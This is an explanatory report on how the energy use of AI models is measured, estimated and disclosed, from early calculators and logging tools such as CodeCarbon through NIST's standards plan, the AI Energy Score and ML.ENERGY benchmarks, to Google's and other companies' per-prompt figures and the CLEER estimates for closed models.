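# Measuring and standardizing the reporting of energy used by AI models

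## What an AI energy figure contains, and the tools that existed by 2024

AI models use electricity during training and every time someone uses them. Researchers have published estimates of that electricity since 2019, and some companies now disclose their own figures, but the numbers often disagree, partly because there is no agreed method for deciding what to include. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which lists a standard for measuring the resource use of AI models as a global need, but one that should follow further scientific work. Researchers already had several measuring tools by then.

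### Power, energy and the measurement boundary

Power is the rate at which energy is used, and its unit, the watt, equals one joule per second. Energy is power added up over time. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours (Wh), or one kilowatt-hour (kWh).

A model uses energy in training, the computation that produces it before release, and in inference, the running of the finished model to answer requests. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) points out that training often uses more of the energy in research, but that in a commercial service that runs the model millions of times a day, inference uses far more over the model's lifetime. A training figure usually covers one whole run, while an inference figure needs a functional unit, the piece of work to which the energy is assigned, such as one answer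 or one image.

Both kinds of figure also need a measurement boundary, a list of the equipment whose energy they include. Most of the computation happens on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. But a server also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and fans, and the data centre uses more energy to cool the machines and convert their power. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment.

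An invented example shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose a server produces 10,000 answers an hour while its accelerators draw 4 kW and its other components draw 1 kW. The operator also keeps spare machines on for busy periods, and this server's share of their idle power is 0.5 kW.

| What the figure includes | Power | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 4 kW | 0.4 Wh |
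| The whole server | 5 kW | 0.5 Wh |
| The server and the building (PUE 1.2) | 6 kW | 0.6 Wh |
| The server, the idle reserve and the building | 6.6 kW | 0.66 Wh |

The bottom figure is 65% higher than the top one, for the same model giving the same answers on the same machine. Real figures differ in the same way. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, covers only accelerators, while Google's production figures include idle machines and the building. Changing the functional unit changes the figure much more. If an AI agent needs 20 such answers to finish one job, the server in the example uses 13.2 Wh per job, and a journalist could truthfully report either 0.4 Wh or 13.2 Wh as the energy of "a request".

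### Estimating from hours and hardware

The modern discussion started with Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (NLP is natural language processing). They ran the training code of several language models on their own GPUs for at most a day each, sampled the power draw of GPU, CPU and memory, and took the full training time and the hardware from the papers that had introduced the models. Their formula for the energy in kilowatt-hours was

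$$E = \frac{1.58\,t\,(p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

where $t$ is the training time in hours, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the average draw of the CPUs and the memory in watts, $p_g$ is the average draw of one GPU and $g$ is the number of GPUs. The factor 1.58 is the PUE, the world average for data centres in 2018. For the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model whose design underlies most language models since, this gave 201 kWh.

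The paper became famous for a different number. It estimated that a neural architecture search, in which software automatically tries out many network designs, emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. That number was an extrapolation, and it depended heavily on the choice of stand-in model and hardware. The search took a reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues converted these into 274,120 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, assuming the speed of the larger Transformer (84 hours per 300,000 steps). They also estimated the time on TPUs, using the speed of a smaller model, but gave no energy figure because there was no public data on how much power TPUs draw.

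Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, put the error in outside estimates of this kind at between 100 and 100,000 times for papers that had not published their own emissions. Several of these researchers worked at Google, which had a stake in the answer but could also measure its energy use directly. They recommended that the people who train a model publish the figure themselves.

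A tool for doing that quickly had appeared within months of the Strubell paper. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, presented a web calculator, which is still online as ML CO2 Impact. A researcher picks a hardware type, a number of hours, a cloud provider and a region. The site returns an estimate in kilograms of CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into CO2, along with a ready-made paragraph to paste into a paper. Behind this and most similar estimates lies the same pair of equations:

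- energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × PUE
- emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The calculator's template paragraph has no field for PUE. It reports the power per chip as the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rating for roughly the most power a chip draws under sustained load.

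That substitution is convenient because anyone can look up a rating, but the error can be large. The larger Transformer trained for 84 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. NVIDIA rates the common plug-in version of that chip at 250 W, so the rated-power estimate is 8 × 250 W × 84 h, or 168 kWh before any PUE. Strubell and colleagues put the average draw at 1,515 W for GPUs, CPUs and memory together, which gives 127 kWh. The rated-power estimate is about a third higher, even though it omits the CPUs and memory. The 1,515 W figure is also an approximation, scaled up from a short sample on other hardware. Some analysts correct for the overstatement by assuming that GPUs work at a fixed fraction of capacity. With 33%, a value that Henderson and colleagues cite from earlier work, the estimate falls to 55 kWh, less than half the sampled figure. In a job that relies heavily on the CPU, omitting the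 CPUs and memory could outweigh the overstated GPU draw and make the rated-power estimate too low.

The second equation adds more variation because emissions per kilowatt-hour depend on the grid. Lacoste and colleagues gave a range from 20 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour on a renewable grid to 820 grams on a fossil-fuel grid. At those two values, the 201 kWh used by the Transformer run would produce 4 kg or 165 kg. Differences in emissions therefore partly reflect differences between grids, so energy is the better quantity for comparing models.

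Lacoste and colleagues called the calculator's output an approximation with a large margin of error. They limited it to training, while noting that inference at scale also takes a lot of energy. In a notice on the code repository for *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*, Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt have since described the calculator as "passively maintained", with no active updates to data or code.

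### Logging power during a run

Henderson and colleagues wanted researchers to record energy use while a job ran instead of reconstructing it afterwards. In a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they found one that measured energy in some way and none that gave carbon emissions. Only 46 named their hardware and 45 gave a running time, so an outsider could have used even the simple calculator on fewer than half of them.

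They also tested a popular shortcut, which is to use a model's count of arithmetic operations as a proxy for energy. They ran trained image classifiers 50,000 times on a single picture and recorded the energy used. The operation count explained about 8% of the variation in energy across different network designs, but 99.9% within one family of designs, called VGG. An operation count can thus rank the small and large versions of one design, but it is a poor guide to which of two different designs uses less energy.

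Their own tool, *experiment-impact-tracker*, needs a few extra lines in a researcher's code. It then runs in the background and logs the power draw of CPU and GPU, the share of each that the job uses, the hardware and software versions, the start and end times, and the carbon intensity of the local grid. The shares matter because several people often use one machine. The CPU's built-in counter covers the whole processor, so two researchers who log it at the same time would each report the other's energy as well. The tracker therefore assigns each job a part of the total:

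$$E = \text{PUE} \times \sum_{p} \left(s_{\text{mem}}E_{\text{mem}} + s_{\text{cpu}}E_{\text{cpu}} + s_{\text{gpu}}E_{\text{gpu}}\right)$$

The sum runs over all processes $p$ in the job, $E$ with a subscript is a component's energy, and $s$ is the process's share of that component's activity. The PUE was still an assumed value, by default the same 1.58 that Strubell and colleagues had used. Henderson and colleagues proposed that every machine learning paper include a short impact statement and a generated appendix. In the statement for their own experiments, they reported 24.344 kWh and 8.021 kg of CO2-equivalent.

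*Carbontracker* (2020) is similar software that also predicts a training run's footprint. Users can add up its logs over all the training sessions in a project. This matters because a figure for "training the model" can reasonably refer to either training one model or the whole project, and the project's other runs are easy to forget. Strubell and colleagues had earlier found 4,789 training jobs over about six months in the records of one of their own research projects. They estimated that the electricity cost $5 for training a single model and $9,870 for the whole project.

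CodeCarbon, a free Python package first released in November 2020, has the most visible following of any logging tool today. By default it takes a reading every 15 seconds and adds up the energy. Where it can, it uses hardware energy counters, which are running totals kept by the chip. Software reads the total twice and subtracts to get the energy used in between. CodeCarbon's developers regard these counters as more accurate than readings of momentary power, which can miss whatever happens between two samples. The table follows the November 2026 edition of CodeCarbon's *Methodology*.

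| Component | What CodeCarbon reads | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | RAPL counters on Linux (Intel and AMD), the Energy Meter Interface on Windows 11 | An estimate from rated power and CPU load |
| GPU | NVIDIA's NVML or AMD's AMDSMI library | The GPU drops out of the total |
| Memory | Rarely any counter | An estimate from a presumed number of memory modules |
| Building overhead | Nothing | A PUE that the user sets; the default of 1.0 means no overhead |
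| Disks, network, cooling | Nothing | CodeCarbon leaves them out |

The missing fallback for GPUs is the most serious of these, since the GPU often uses most of the energy in AI work. On a shared GPU, CodeCarbon instead overcounts, because it attributes the whole chip's energy use to one user's job.

When CodeCarbon cannot read a processor's RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) counters, it makes a rough estimate of CPU power. Most recent processors have these counters, but many Linux systems let only an administrator read them, so an ordinary user may well get the estimate. CodeCarbon looks up the processor's rated power in a list of more than 2,000 models and scales it by how busy the processor is. If the model is not listed, CodeCarbon normally assumes 4 watts per processor thread. At half load, the default setting gives 21% of rated power, while the setting meant for shared machines gives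 50%. The developers say the code cites no source for either curve's shape. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* reports that, on the processors they profiled, the estimate ranged from 60% below the RAPL reading to 190% above it.

A reader of the finished report cannot easily tell which case applied. CodeCarbon logs the source of its CPU figure at startup, but its output doesn't record the source of the carbon intensity. If it fails to identify the location, it uses a world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the result looks the same as one from live grid data. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) checked both the web calculator and CodeCarbon against metered energy in hundreds of experiments, on the grounds that such tools make pragmatic assumptions and neglect important factors.

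CodeCarbon is still maintained. Version 3.3.3 came out on 22 November 2026, and a French non-profit, Code Carbon, now supports what began as a volunteer project, according to CodeCarbon (2026). The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *CodeCarbon* entry lists it as a verified digital public good since January 2026. Pepy.tech's *codecarbon* page counts about 4.5 million downloads, including automated ones. It also shows that the most downloaded release of the last quarter, with 30% of the total, was 2.7.1, from September 2024. Version 2 assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, as an earlier edition of CodeCarbon's *Methodology* explains, while version 3 assumes about 5 watts per memory module. For a server with a terabyte of memory, the old rule gives 384 watts and the new one 38, so two papers that both report using CodeCarbon can differ tenfold on memory power.

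CodeCarbon also works only on a machine the user controls. This limit matters more now than it did in 2020, when researchers mostly trained their own models. For models that people use through a company's online service, CodeCarbon's developers refer users to a separate program, EcoLogits.

Good tools did not make reporting routine. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) surveyed the training emissions of 95 models, still found earlier work too narrow to represent the field, and proposed a central repository for such figures. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing tools for testing language models in August 2026 and found that none measured the energy of its own test runs. The VERA dashboard, in use at the bank BNP Paribas, does. The figures that do exist are hard to compare. *AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026) notes that CodeCarbon,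 *Carbontracker* and the others mainly report raw measurements, with no rule for normalizing or comparing them.

### The NIST plan of July 2024

A standard would supply such a rule. In January 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked NIST to develop one. Its paper, *NIST should develop energy transparency standards for AI models*, recommends that NIST and the Department of Energy work out a best practice for assessing the energy used in both training and inference, perhaps with a fixed set of tests and hardware so that results would be comparable.

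NIST's plan, numbered AI 100-5, came out six months later. Its origin was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which called for a plan for American engagement in international AI standards, and it covers far more than energy. It sorts possible subjects for standards into three tiers, by four criteria:

- how well defined and widely recognized the need for an international standard is
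- how much worldwide involvement would improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption
- how much more useful the standard would be if it arrived soon
- whether the underlying science exists, or can be improved enough to support a sound standard

NIST assigned subjects to tiers by judgment, without scores, and noted that the placements might need revision as knowledge grew. The top tier holds subjects that are urgent and ready for standardization, including terminology, security and privacy, and the management of training data. The bottom tier holds subjects that still need significant foundational work, such as techniques for explaining a model's outputs.

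NIST places energy between them, in section 4.2, under the heading "Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity before standardization". The item is titled "Measuring resource consumption of AI models", which the executive summary narrows to energy consumption. NIST notes that as some models have come to need more computing and be used more widely, concerns about cost and environmental impact have grown. It says researchers have explored methods and metrics for energy but still lack standard ones, and that "more foundational work seems necessary" before anyone can properly start on a standard.

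The other two entries in the second tier are conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard) and datasets for testing. Both have to wait because the standards they would serve do not exist yet. Resource consumption is the only second-tier entry that NIST held back for lack of basic understanding of metrics and methods. Elsewhere in the plan, NIST argues that a standard developed before the science is ready may be useless, harmful or even technically incoherent.

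Reading a GPU's energy counter was a solved problem by 2024, but tools still differed in how they used the reading. By default, *experiment-impact-tracker* multiplied it by 1.58 to account for the rest of the building's energy use, while CodeCarbon multiplied it by 1.0, so the default settings alone could make one report of a run 58% higher than another. Closing part of that gap required research, such as finding out what real data centres and workloads consume. But a good part of it required only agreement on a boundary and a unit, and it is less clear that this agreement had to wait for more research.

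NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 as AI 100-5e2025. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as "minor editorial updates". Moving a subject from one tier to another would hardly fit that description, so NIST's assessment of energy measurement was very likely the same nine months later.

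## Comparing open-weight models on fixed hardware, 2025 to 2026

It is easiest to agree on a measurement boundary and a unit for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on the same chip with the same inputs. Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell compared the energy use of models across tasks in *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), and the AI Energy Score turned that kind of comparison into a public rating. Salesforce built it with Carnegie Mellon University, the model developer Cohere and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The partners presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The first edition covered 166 models and ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), and used a label of one to five stars like those on household appliances.

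### How the AI Energy Score tests a model

The tasks include text generation, summarization, image generation and speech recognition. AI Energy Score chose them by popularity on Hugging Face's site and tests every model in the same way:

1. Each task has 1,000 inputs, taken in equal parts from three existing datasets. For text generation these are WikiText, OSCAR and UltraChat, and the inputs add up to 369,139 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
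2. The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and handles one input at a time, which is a batch size of 1. Only models too large for one H100 may use several.
3. CodeCarbon records the energy of GPU, CPU and memory while the machine prepares the input, reads it and produces the output.
4. The whole test runs ten times. The score is the average GPU energy in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

On the AI Energy Score leaderboard of December 2025, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B used 17.38 Wh per 1,000 text-generation queries and Microsoft's phi-4 used 28.74 Wh, or about 0.017 and 0.029 Wh per query. Distilgpt2, a compressed version of a 2019 model, used the least, at 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries.

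Users can inspect CPU and memory energy, but it doesn't count towards the score because the designers wanted to compare models, and servers with the same GPU can differ in their other components. The designers' formula for total energy adds CPU, memory, networking and storage to the GPU figure, then multiplies by PUE, but users have to find those other values themselves. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also meters only GPUs, partly because software can read a GPU's energy without physical access to the machine. It cites an estimate that GPUs account for 50–70% of the power provisioned in a data centre. If actual consumption splits the same way, the full figure is 1.4 to 2 times the GPU figure. Leaving out the rest probably has little effect on how models rank on one type of server, but it makes the score a poor estimate of the total energy an answer uses. Google's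 *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) likewise notes that existing approaches mainly count active accelerators.

### What the stars compare

The AI Energy Score assigns stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest GPU energy for a task into five equal bands. Models in the lowest-energy band get five stars. Text generation has three classes by model size, so that a model that fits on a consumer graphics card isn't rated against one that needs several data-centre GPUs.

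The designers chose stars because people know them, and made them relative so that the ratings would keep up as models improve. The drawback is that a model's stars depend on what else was in the test. These four models are all in the smallest size class:

| Model | Test round | Wh per 1,000 queries | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | February 2025 | 17.38 | 3 |
| phi-4 | February 2025 | 28.74 | 1 |
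| gemma-3-4b-pt | December 2025 | 34.39 | 4 |
| granite-4.0-h-tiny | December 2025 | 81.82 | 1 |

Google's gemma-3-4b-pt used 20% more energy than phi-4 but got three more stars. The ratings appear to use a separate scale for each round. In February the range ran from 1.31 to 28.74 Wh, so each star covered about 5.5 Wh. In December a single model, IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny, raised the top of the range to 81.82 Wh, and each star covered about 15.5 Wh. The official method calls for recalculating old ratings at every update, but this had not been done for the December leaderboard. Recalculation would not have fixed the problem, because ratings would still have changed when the models had not. On a single scale from 1.31 to 81.82 Wh, phi-4 would rise from one star to four and Llama-3.1-8B from three to five.

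The designers also offer sample contract language under which a material deviation from the disclosed score may count as a breach. A buyer who uses it would do better to specify the energy use in watt-hours than the star rating.

Star ratings also don't measure the quality of a model's answers. The five text-generation models with the lowest energy figures include the original GPT of 2018 and several versions of GPT-2, which hardly anyone would choose for a chatbot today. The designers recommend that users weigh accuracy and speed alongside the rating. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) likewise favours star ratings as one consideration among several when an organisation buys AI.

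An alternative is to combine accuracy and energy into one rating. *Smart but Costly?* (2025) runs models on software engineering tasks, records accuracy and the energy used by the CPU, GPU and memory, and gives each model a single rating from 1 to 5. But any combined rating depends on a judgment about how much accuracy a watt-hour is worth, and buyers will disagree about that. It seems cleaner to set a minimum quality and compare energy only among the models that reach it. *Position* (2026), a paper on energy as a measure of language model performance, similarly argues that energy per token is comparable only at fixed targets for quality and service.

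### Closed models and reasoning models

A company that won't release its model can still take part. It downloads the test software in a Docker container, runs it on its own H100s, uploads the log files and attests that they are accurate. The model never leaves the company, but the organisers have to rely on that attestation.

Salesforce said at launch that it would be the first developer to disclose scores for its proprietary models, and it published a label for one of them, TextBase-70B. Scores for the closed models that millions of people use every day would matter more, and Hugging Face named those models as a goal for the next stage. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) found that transparency about AI's environmental costs had declined while deployment accelerated. Boris Gamazaychikov and Sasha Luccioni, two of the paper's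 four authors, also work on the AI Energy Score.

The most important change in the December 2025 edition was a separate task for reasoning, where a model may write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that, over 1,000 prompts, reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. The leaderboard gives an idea of the absolute amounts.

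| Model | Text generation, Wh per 1,000 queries | Reasoning, Wh per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 |

The gaps here are much wider than 30 times, from 46 times for Qwen3-0.6B to almost 700 times for SmolLM3-3B. But each gap is between two different tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching reasoning on. The gaps do show that a text-generation score is a poor guide to energy use on a reasoning workload. For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and SmolLM3-3B use almost the same energy in the first column, but SmolLM3-3B, the smaller model, uses 35% more in the second.

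### Batching

The test condition that differs most from real service is the batch size of 1. To produce one token, a GPU has to load the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory. With a single request, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for the parameters to load. A server that processes many requests together can load the parameters once and produce a token for each request.

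In the following invented example, each answer has 300 tokens.

| Requests at once | GPU power | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per second, total | Energy per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 W | 50 | 50 | 0.67 Wh | 6 s |
| 8 | 480 W | 48 | 384 | 0.10 Wh | 6.25 s |
| 32 | 600 W | 40 | 1,280 | 0.04 Wh | 7.5 s |

At 32 requests, the GPU draws 50% more power but does more than 25 times the work. The energy per answer therefore falls by a factor of 17, but each user waits 1.5 seconds longer.

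The designers fixed the batch size at 1 so that differences in batching would not affect the comparison between models. Hugging Face later acknowledged, in a post on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, that batching can improve efficiency further in practice. But batching doesn't lower every model's energy by the same factor, so it can change their ranking. Chung and colleagues tested two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Small (7 billion), and found that Small can use less energy per request than Mini as the batch grows. Each request in progress takes up GPU memory, and Mini needs three times as much per request as Small, so fewer requests fit. A test at batch size 1 can't detect this effect, and I think that is the most serious objection to using the AI Energy Score to choose a model for a busy service.

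### Measuring under realistic load

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark, from the University of Michigan, tries to reproduce a busy service. It runs models with vLLM, a program that companies use to serve language models, and sends in a large set of requests at once. Requests start and finish at different moments, so nobody can read the energy of a single one off a meter. Chung and colleagues therefore use only the steady state, the period when the batch is as large as the server's settings allow:

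$$E_{\text{request}} = \frac{E_{\text{steady}}}{T_{\text{steady}}} \times \bar{T}_{\text{request}}$$

Here $E_{\text{steady}}$ is the GPU energy used in that period, $T_{\text{steady}}$ is the number of tokens produced in it, and $\bar{T}_{\text{request}}$ is the average length of an answer in tokens. The last term keeps wordy models from looking more efficient than they are, because the energy used for an answer rises in proportion to its length. Mistral Large's answers, for example, were 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B's.

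The 2025 paper covers 40 model architectures and six tasks. It also reports that estimating energy from rated power, as the early calculators did, gave 4.1 times the measured energy for one small model on an H100. Llama 3.1 8B used 44% less energy per answer when slowed from its fastest setting to 77 milliseconds per token, which is still faster than most people read. Version 3.0, which The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced in February 2026, added reasoning problems, NVIDIA's B200 accelerator and newer models such as DeepSeek R1.

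A permanently full server is also an idealization, because real demand rises and falls. *Position* reports that the observed share of a system's physical capacity that becomes actual output ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. ML.ENERGY's figures are therefore probably low for a service with quiet hours, while the AI Energy Score's are high for a busy one.

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, measured how much the workload and serving software affect energy use. They grouped records of real requests by length and estimated the GPU energy needed to process them in the largest batches that fit on an NVIDIA A6000. They compared plain PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, with an optimized vLLM set-up. The baseline was a theoretical minimum for energy use, calculated as if the GPU always worked at its rated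 speed and power.

| Requests | PyTorch, above the minimum | vLLM, above the minimum | Saving from vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats (BurstGPT) | 507% | 64% | 73% |
| Long chats (Azure) | 490% | 64% | 72% |
| Code completion (Azure) | 103% | 27% | 38% |

The saving on code requests is about half as large, probably because they have long inputs and very short outputs. A GPU processes an input in parallel, which already keeps it well used, so there is less waste to remove.

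Other techniques saved energy under some conditions and used more under others. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, cut energy use by up to 29% at small batch sizes but raised it by 26% at a batch size of 128. Splitting a job over four GPUs made it 61% faster but used 55% more energy. A figure for a model's energy per answer therefore applies only to a particular workload and software set-up.

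MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite for the speed of AI hardware and software, has an optional power measurement with a wider boundary, in which testers meter the whole system with a physical power analyzer. Chung and colleagues point out that only people with direct access to the hardware can run this test, and that MLPerf covers at most a few model designs per task. It is the better source on a machine's efficiency but is of little help in choosing between dozens of models.

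| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY | MLPerf power measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment metered | GPU | GPU | Whole system |
| Load | One request at a time | Full batches | Prescribed scenarios |
| Best suited to | Comparing models under identical conditions | Estimating GPU energy in a busy service | Comparing machines |

### A minimum reporting list

None of these benchmarks helps with the many papers that report energy from their own set-ups. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, a paper by Dell researchers, illustrate the problem with one image classifier on one small NVIDIA computer. Depending on the software that ran it, the energy per image was anywhere from 0.065 to 4.054 joules. They propose that every benchmark report at least:

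- the sustained power of the whole platform, not just the accelerator, over at least 60 seconds of continuous work
- the mean response time and its 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, from at least 1,000 runs after warm-up
- the energy per inference, calculated as mean power times mean response time, with both numbers shown
- the time needed to compile the model for the hardware
- the GPU, the software versions, the numerical precision and the batch size

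The headline figures of the AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY don't meet the first item on the list. The third item needs a correction for batched services. In the batching example above, 600 W times 7.5 seconds gives 4,500 joules, but that energy produced 32 answers, so the result has to be divided by 32. The list also omits answer quality and the building's overhead. *Position* recommends reporting both, with energy per token listed next to accuracy, response time and power adjusted for PUE.

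## Energy figures for commercial AI services, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can't run the closed models behind services such as ChatGPT on a test machine to measure their energy use. The companies that offer these services can measure it, but until mid-2025 the largest of them kept the results private. Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google had not shared internal figures for training or running their models. The number most often quoted was an outside estimate of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query, about ten times the figure for a Google search. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2025, puts a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly 0.3 Wh. It attributes the difference to more efficient models and hardware, and to an overly pessimistic token count in the older estimate.

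### What the companies disclosed

In a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not say how the figure was measured or what it included. If it covers only accelerators, the total would be about 0.58 Wh, assuming the proportions that Google later reported.

The French developer Mistral AI followed in July with a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, made with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. The analysis gives 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer, but no energy figure. Readers can't calculate the energy from the emissions without knowing the carbon intensity of the electricity used. At France's average of 41 grams per kilowatt-hour, 1.14 grams would correspond to 28 Wh, and at the US average of 384 grams, to 3 Wh. Both values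 would be too high if part of the emissions came from making the hardware.

Google published by far the most detailed account in August 2025. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Google took the measurement on its working service:

1. It listed every model that serves the app, including supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts.
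2. It matched the models to the machines that run them, recorded power at the machines' power supplies, and logged how long each machine was assigned to a model and how long it sat idle.
3. It added up the energy over all machines and hours and multiplied by the PUE of each site.
4. It divided each model's energy by the number of prompts over at least a day.

Google also calculated a narrower figure for comparison with benchmarks. It counts only the energy used by accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the machines are busiest.

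| Component | Narrow count, Wh | Full count, Wh | Share of full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 | 58% |
| CPU and memory | left out | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | left out | 0.02 | 10% |
| Building overhead | left out | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 | |

Even the full count leaves out training, data storage, external networks and the user's own device.

### The median and the 33-fold fall

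To calculate its median energy per prompt, Google averages the energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the average for the model that serves the middle prompt.

Suppose one model serves 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, another serves 30% at 0.5 Wh, and a third serves 10% at 5 Wh. The published figure, a median, would be 0.2 Wh, while the mean would be 0.77 Wh. The third model would use about 65% of the energy without affecting the median.

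Google says it chose the median because a small share of prompts, with very long texts or on underused machines, can pull the mean far from a typical user's energy use, and because this share varies over time. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, objects that Google could easily have supplied the mean, the range and the skew as well. The objection is fair, since Google already has each model's average and number of prompts, which are all it needs to calculate the mean. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give the total.

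Google also reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 2.9 Wh estimate for ChatGPT that Epoch AI had considered too high. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. It lists smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, trained with its larger ones as teachers, among the causes. The published breakdown doesn't distinguish between making a model more efficient and switching to a smaller one, and such a switch can change the median abruptly. In the example above, if the share of the model that uses the least energy fell from 60% to 45%, the median would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 Wh with no change in any model.

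Energy per prompt can also fall while total use rises. Google's electricity consumption rose 39%, from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi considers generative AI almost certainly responsible, but the company-wide total doesn't separate out the electricity used for Gemini prompts.

Critics also question the water and carbon figures that Google derives from its energy figure. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, or five drops, which covers cooling at its data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers think the real figure is far higher once it includes water used by power plants. Google's energy measurement covers only equipment under its operational control, which excludes power plants. For emissions,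 Google used 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits its purchases of clean energy. Using the average for the grids that supply its data centres, 345 grams, would make the prompt's electricity emissions 3.7 times as high.

No major provider seems to have disclosed more in 2026. In September, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) found that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) adds that none publishes energy per token. Business customers can get some emissions data, and Google Cloud reports the Gemini API as a separate product, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not break the figures down by model. A median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research often appears alongside the Google and OpenAI figures,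 but it was calculated for large models in general and uses no measurements from Microsoft's own services.

### Estimating closed models from their speed

Outsiders can still observe how fast a closed model answers. CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, uses that speed to estimate energy. Its publisher is the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov founded after their work on the AI Energy Score. At the launch on 29 September 2026, Sustainable AI Group described four steps:

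1. Testing: the researchers ran more than 20 open-weight models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. They varied the chips, the batch size and the way they split a model over several chips, in over 2,400 runs with more than 425 million tokens.
2. Mapping: they matched each closed model to the open models whose performance is most similar. Llopis-Garcia puts the number of matches at five per closed model.
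3. Projection: they used the closed model's published speed to place it on the power curves they had measured for its matches.
4. Distribution: they expressed the result as a range of plausible values.

The projection works because speed reflects batching, but it is sensitive to small errors. In the previous section's invented example, going from one request to eight slowed each answer only from 50 to 48 tokens per second but cut its energy from 0.67 to 0.10 Wh. On a curve that steep, a 4% error in speed would produce an almost sevenfold error in energy. Real curves may be less steep, and using several matches should reduce such errors, but a range is still the right way to report the estimate.

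*The Real Cost of Context* (2026) uses a related method that measures response time and energy together on local machines. It finds the local set-up whose response times vary with input and output length in the same way as the closed service's, and takes that set-up's energy use as the estimate for the service. The estimate depends on which set-up is chosen, because two set-ups can be equally fast but draw different amounts of power, and response times alone can't show which one a provider uses.

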